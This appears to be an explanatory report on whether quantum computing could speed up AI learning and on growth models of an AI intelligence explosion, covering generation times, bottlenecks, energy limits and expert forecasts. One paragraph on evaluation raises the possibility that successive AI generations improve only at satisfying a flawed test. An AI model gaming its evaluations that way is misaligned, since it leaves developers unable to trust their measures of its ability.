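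Some quantum computers already produce results that are very hard to reproduce on classical computers, though these results have no known practical use. On July 30, 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced that a 70-qubit program that ran for about 15 minutes had met their criteria for quantum advantage. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026) explains how they discarded runs with detected errors and certified the quality of the rest without simulating the program. Improved classical methods can quickly make such results reproducible. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026) reports that researchers soon calculated the exact probabilities for a first 70-qubit program of this type, whose qubits formed a line.

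### Learning from quantum experiments

A quantum computer could also give AI information that ordinary measurements destroy. Measuring a particle's vertical spin makes its horizontal spin random, so a physicist with one particle has to choose which to measure. If a quantum memory holds two identically prepared particles, a joint measurement can show whether their vertical spins agree and whether their horizontal spins agree. By measuring many such pairs, the physicist can estimate the strength of both spins from the same data.

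The difference can be enormous for larger systems. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues that some properties of quantum systems take exponentially fewer experiments to learn when a quantum computer can process several copies together. This improves sample efficiency because measuring each copy separately discards information before any analysis begins, and by the data processing inequality no amount of reasoning can recover it.

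Huang's group demonstrated the advantage on up to 40 qubits, but only with states that the processor itself had prepared. Studying an unknown material would require transferring its quantum state into the computer intact. Gundlach and colleagues also doubt that the advantage extends to language or images and think it may be limited to subjects such as physics and chemistry.

Quantum simulations could provide training data without new experiments. Physicists know the equations that govern electrons in molecules, but the consequences are often too hard to calculate. A quantum computer could calculate some of them accurately, and an AI could learn from the results to predict how similar molecules behave. This would bring part of chemistry closer to closed domains such as chess, which AlphaZero taught itself to play given only the rules.

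Early quantum computers would produce such data slowly. Proctor and colleagues assume that a calculation for FeMoco takes five days. At that rate, one machine would need about 2,300 years to produce 170,000 results, the number of protein structures used to train AlphaFold.

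## What growth models and experts say about when limits would bind

Estimates of how far effective compute could grow on Earth range from 12 to 23 orders of magnitude. How soon AI could reach those limits depends on how fast it improves, which could change once AI systems do most of the research that improves them. Economists and AI researchers model this feedback with growth equations.

### The basic growth equation

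The simplest version is:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here A is ability, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, and k is a constant. The exponent r sets how strongly ability feeds back into improvement. If r is 1, doubling ability doubles the rate of improvement, and growth is exponential. If r is 0.5, doubling ability multiplies the rate by only about 1.41, and growth is slower than exponential. If r is 2, doubling ability quadruples the rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

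Small differences in r matter a great deal. The table starts from an ability of 1 and sets k to 1 per year:

| r | Time to improve a thousandfold | Time to improve a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 years | 999,999 years |
| 0.5 | 61 years | 1,998 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 13.8 years |
| 2 | 0.999 years | 0.999999 years |

When r is 2, the climb from a thousand to a million takes less than nine hours, and ability becomes infinite after exactly one year. Every r above 1 leads to infinity in finite time. According to Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, this happens no later than A₀^(1−r)/(k(r − 1)), where A₀ is the starting ability, if ability always improves at least as fast as the equation requires. They also explain that physical limits can rule this out. If a data centre's power and bandwidth cap the rate of improvement, ability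 can rise no faster than a straight line.

Ord explains that several recent models derive r from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 equation for research. When AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips, r equals 1 + λ − β. Here λ measures how much extra progress a larger research workforce produces, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is larger than β.

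In these models, A usually measures efficiency, meaning how many human-level researchers the chips can run. Ord points out that the models therefore describe an explosion in the amount of research labour, and that nobody has yet modelled an explosion in intelligence itself. A developer could also use AI to make each researcher cleverer, so Ord thinks the models may give a lower bound on growth.

### Adding a ceiling

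A ceiling K turns exponential growth into an S-shaped curve:

dA/dt = k × A × (1 − A/K)

While ability is far below the ceiling K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. When ability reaches half of K, the percentage growth rate has fallen by half. Near K, growth almost stops.

A model that predicts infinite ability can still be accurate for most of the growth before a ceiling. Suppose r is 2 and the ceiling is a trillion times the starting ability. Adding the same bracketed term to this equation imposes the ceiling, but the curves with and without it stay within about 2% of each other until ability has risen a billionfold, which is nine of the twelve orders of magnitude. Ord compares this to physics, where an infinity in a model often means that an effect the model omits must take over before that point.

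### Why generation time matters

These equations assume that every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, a developer has to design, train and test a new system before it can help build its successor. Ord's main argument is that the time this takes, the generation time, largely determines what kind of explosion is possible.

If each round of improvement takes six months, ten years allow only 20 rounds, and 20 finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. Growth could still be extremely fast. If ability started at 2 and every round squared it, it would be a number with more than 300,000 digits after ten years.

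To reach infinity by a fixed date, a system would have to complete infinitely many rounds before then, so the generation time would have to fall towards zero quickly enough for the total time to be finite. Rounds of one year, half a year, a quarter and so on take two years in total, but rounds of one year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on have no finite total. Ord proves that if the rounds shrink fast enough, adding the same small amount of ability in each one is enough to reach infinity. If they don't, no size of improvement is enough.

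Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985, in which AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They run on those computers themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years.

Now suppose no round can take less than a month. The first five doublings take just under four years and make the computers 32 times faster. After that, speed doubles every month, or about 4,000-fold a year. A trillionfold improvement takes 40 doublings, or 6.8 years from the start. The one-month minimum turns the explosion into very fast exponential growth, which a ceiling on computing speed would eventually level off.

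Ord considers a minimum generation time very likely. A round of improvement can take decades if it involves developing a new way to print chips, and months if it involves designing better training. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are only a small part of what makes it capable, so repeated rewriting would soon stop helping.

If each round of improvement multiplies ability by a constant factor, Ord expects ability to grow exponentially at the pace of human research, then accelerate as AI shortens the rounds. Ability would then grow at a faster exponential rate, set by machine speed, and finally approach a ceiling. If each round instead added a constant amount, ability would grow linearly once the rounds stopped getting shorter.

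The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't determine how short the rounds could become. A minimum of one month and a minimum of one year both rule out infinite growth, but the first allows up to 120 rounds in a decade and the second allows only 10.

### Work that AI cannot speed up

AI can shorten rounds of AI research only to the extent that it can do the work in them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a large set of tasks, some of which only people can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks.

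Efficiency alone isn't enough, because the remaining human tasks hold everything up. If α is the share of tasks that AI can do, then even unlimited computing power can speed up research by at most:

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

σ measures how easily extra work on some tasks can make up for less work on others. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks. If research requires all tasks in fixed proportions, σ is 0 and the maximum speed-up is tenfold, because people can concentrate on the remaining tenth. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the maximum is about 370-fold.

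Greater capability alone isn't enough either. If an AI learns to do more tasks but runs on the same chips, it has to divide their computing power among more tasks, so the total supply of research labour does not grow.

Tadepalli therefore calculates separate returns for efficiency and capability. In recent years, efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. The return for efficiency is the ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors, 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, so each doubling of total research effort made AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate a return of 3.45 for capability. Progress keeps speeding up without extra people or chips only if both returns are above 1, as they are in these estimates.

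Both numbers are very uncertain. When Tadepalli made 200,000 random draws of the inputs from plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect how much published estimates disagree. Efficiency had the weaker return in 80% of the draws. Its growth rate accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together.

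The model sets no upper limit on ability and assumes that returns stay the same however advanced AI becomes, so it can help show whether growth would accelerate but not where it would stop. It also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. If a laboratory has a fixed number of chips for testing ideas, adding AI researchers may only lengthen the wait to use them.

Genewein and colleagues note that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed have to run ever larger experiments and wait for the results. As in drug development, these waits limit the benefit of faster thinking. If experiments and training take up half of each cycle, instant thinking would only double the pace of research.

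Research also gets harder as a field matures. The DeepMind group cites an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. The group argues that a developer could run 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by giving them priority over other work, or within weeks by installing more hardware. That could make up for a shortage of researchers, but it would not make experiments finish sooner.

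### A worked timetable

Forethought's central estimate is that software efficiency can still improve by 12 orders of magnitude. If efficiency keeps growing threefold a year, it gains log₁₀(3) ≈ 0.48 orders of magnitude each year and reaches the limit in about 25 years. If AI makes research ten times faster, it reaches the limit in about two and a half years.

The table changes one assumption at a time:

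| Assumption | At today's research speed | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 12 orders of magnitude, threefold growth a year | 25 years | 2.5 years |
| Only 6 orders of headroom | 13 years | 1.3 years |
| 15 orders of headroom | 31 years | 3.1 years |
| Sixfold growth a year | 15 years | 1.5 years |
| Each order takes 20% more research than the last | 83 years | 8.3 years |

The date when limits would bind depends most on the pace of research and how long that pace can continue. Raising the software ceiling a thousandfold delays the date by only about six years at today's pace, or by seven or eight months if research is ten times faster. A modest rise in the difficulty of each step more than triples the time needed to reach the limits.

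Even 25 years may be optimistic, because efficiency grew threefold a year while laboratories were rapidly adding staff and chips. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that much research effort goes into making use of each new scale of hardware. He expects returns to diminish much faster if the amount of hardware stops growing. This is consistent with the finding that most of the measured efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 depended on how much compute a developer used.

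Energy use would take longer to reach its ceilings. If it grows at a constant rate g, the time left is ln(ceiling/present use)/g, so even a much higher ceiling adds relatively little time. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate that with growth of 15% a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in about 67 years, and energy demand would match the Sun's entire output in about 200. At 3% a year, the same limits are about 330 and 1,000 years away.

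The 15% is the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand, but Nachtrieb and Smith apply it to all the energy people use. Data centres use only about 1/360 of that, and at 15% a year they would need almost 40 years to reach today's total human energy use. But heat would become a serious problem long before the oceans boiled. On Nachtrieb and Smith's assumptions, energy use would pass 10,000 terawatts after about 41 years. If that energy came from fusion or other fuels, its heat alone would warm the planet by more than 5 °C.

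### Where experts expect ability to level off

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau near human level, at least if groups of AIs working together count, because the advantages of digital systems grow with computing power. They are less sure about single systems, which might stop near human level if they cannot form new concepts. They expect progress to follow an S-shaped curve but do not know where it would bend.

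One obstacle they discuss is evaluation. To keep improving an AI, developers need a fast and reliable way to tell whether a new version is better, and nobody has one for general ability far above the human level. Without one, improvement might stall, or each generation might get better only at satisfying a flawed test. Such a stall could happen well below any limit set by physics or information.

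Asked whether intelligence has an upper bound, Christiano said the question resembles asking whether strength has one, because both come in many forms. But he argued that a fixed amount of computation allows only finitely many programs, so for any particular goal one of them must be the best, and he gave the example of the best set of 10^40 operations.

Christiano thinks there is an ideal way to act in any given situation, even if computation is unlimited. An agent that found it would almost certainly have to simulate every universe it might be in, which would be far too slow in the real universe. His argument establishes that a best program exists for any given hardware, but not how good that program is. For example, tic-tac-toe and Go both have a best possible program, but people are close to perfect play only in tic-tac-toe.

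Hutter also believes that intelligence has an upper bound, since no agent can score higher than AIXI on the Legg–Hutter scale. According to Genewein and colleagues, he has explored a future in which digital minds live in a simulated world and keep acquiring computing resources for more minds and richer simulations. As their world sped up, they might notice only that the outside world seemed to slow down. Computing speed could therefore explode even if intelligence had almost stopped rising.

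The neurosurgeon Jeffrey Arle expects ability to approach an asymptote, a level that a curve gets ever closer to without reaching. His view is compatible with Hutter's and with the DeepMind group's S-shaped curve. The important disagreement is about how high the asymptote lies. Chollet puts it not far above human level, at least for learning efficiency, while Hutter doubts that humans are close to it.

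Other researchers expect progress to slow long before any such bound. Christiano gave even odds that software alone could drive an explosion. Such an explosion requires each doubling of research effort to at least double the output of the AI research workforce, and he noted that few industries have achieved returns that high. If AI falls short, further growth would depend on building more chips and power plants, which takes longer.

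Tamay Besiroglu goes further. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, the host summarizes his view as "the whole idea of an intelligence explosion is mistaken or misleading." Besiroglu also helped estimate that ordinary chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as the H100. The two views are compatible, because chips can have that much room to improve without anyone using it up quickly.

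Recent forecasts of AI progress estimate when AI will reach and pass human level, not how far past it AI can go. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by Dwarkesh Patel the same month, Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Either date is compatible with ability leveling off just above the best experts or far beyond them.

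### Forecasting without a precedent

No earlier technology has improved itself in this way, so there is no historical record to fit a model to, as Genewein and colleagues note. Early data from AI itself may not help much. If two S-shaped curves start together, one with a ceiling a million times the starting level and the other a trillion times, they differ by only 0.1% by the time ability has risen a thousandfold. No existing test of AI could detect a difference that small.

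Jafari and colleagues propose estimating r directly, by measuring how fast the rate of improvement rises as ability rises. As with chess ratings, rescaling the underlying test scores can change the result, although they say it does not. For example, if a score grows exponentially, r is 1, but the logarithm of the same score grows in a straight line, so r is 0.

Ord adds that r might change later, so no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion. Growth can also keep speeding up without ability becoming infinite at any future date. This would be the case if ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued.

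Models are more useful for deciding what to measure. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, since a rapid fall would be an early sign of acceleration. Tadepalli wants better data on efficiency because existing estimates of its growth rate differ by a factor of ten. These measurements could improve forecasts for the next few years but would reveal little about a distant ceiling.

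Expert judgement has a similar weakness, because nobody has yet been able to test a prediction of where general ability levels off. The closest precedents are narrow, and they give little reason to think a ceiling would be visible in advance. In Andy Jones's experiments with the board game Hex, extra computation kept raising the programs' ratings at a steady rate almost until they played perfectly.
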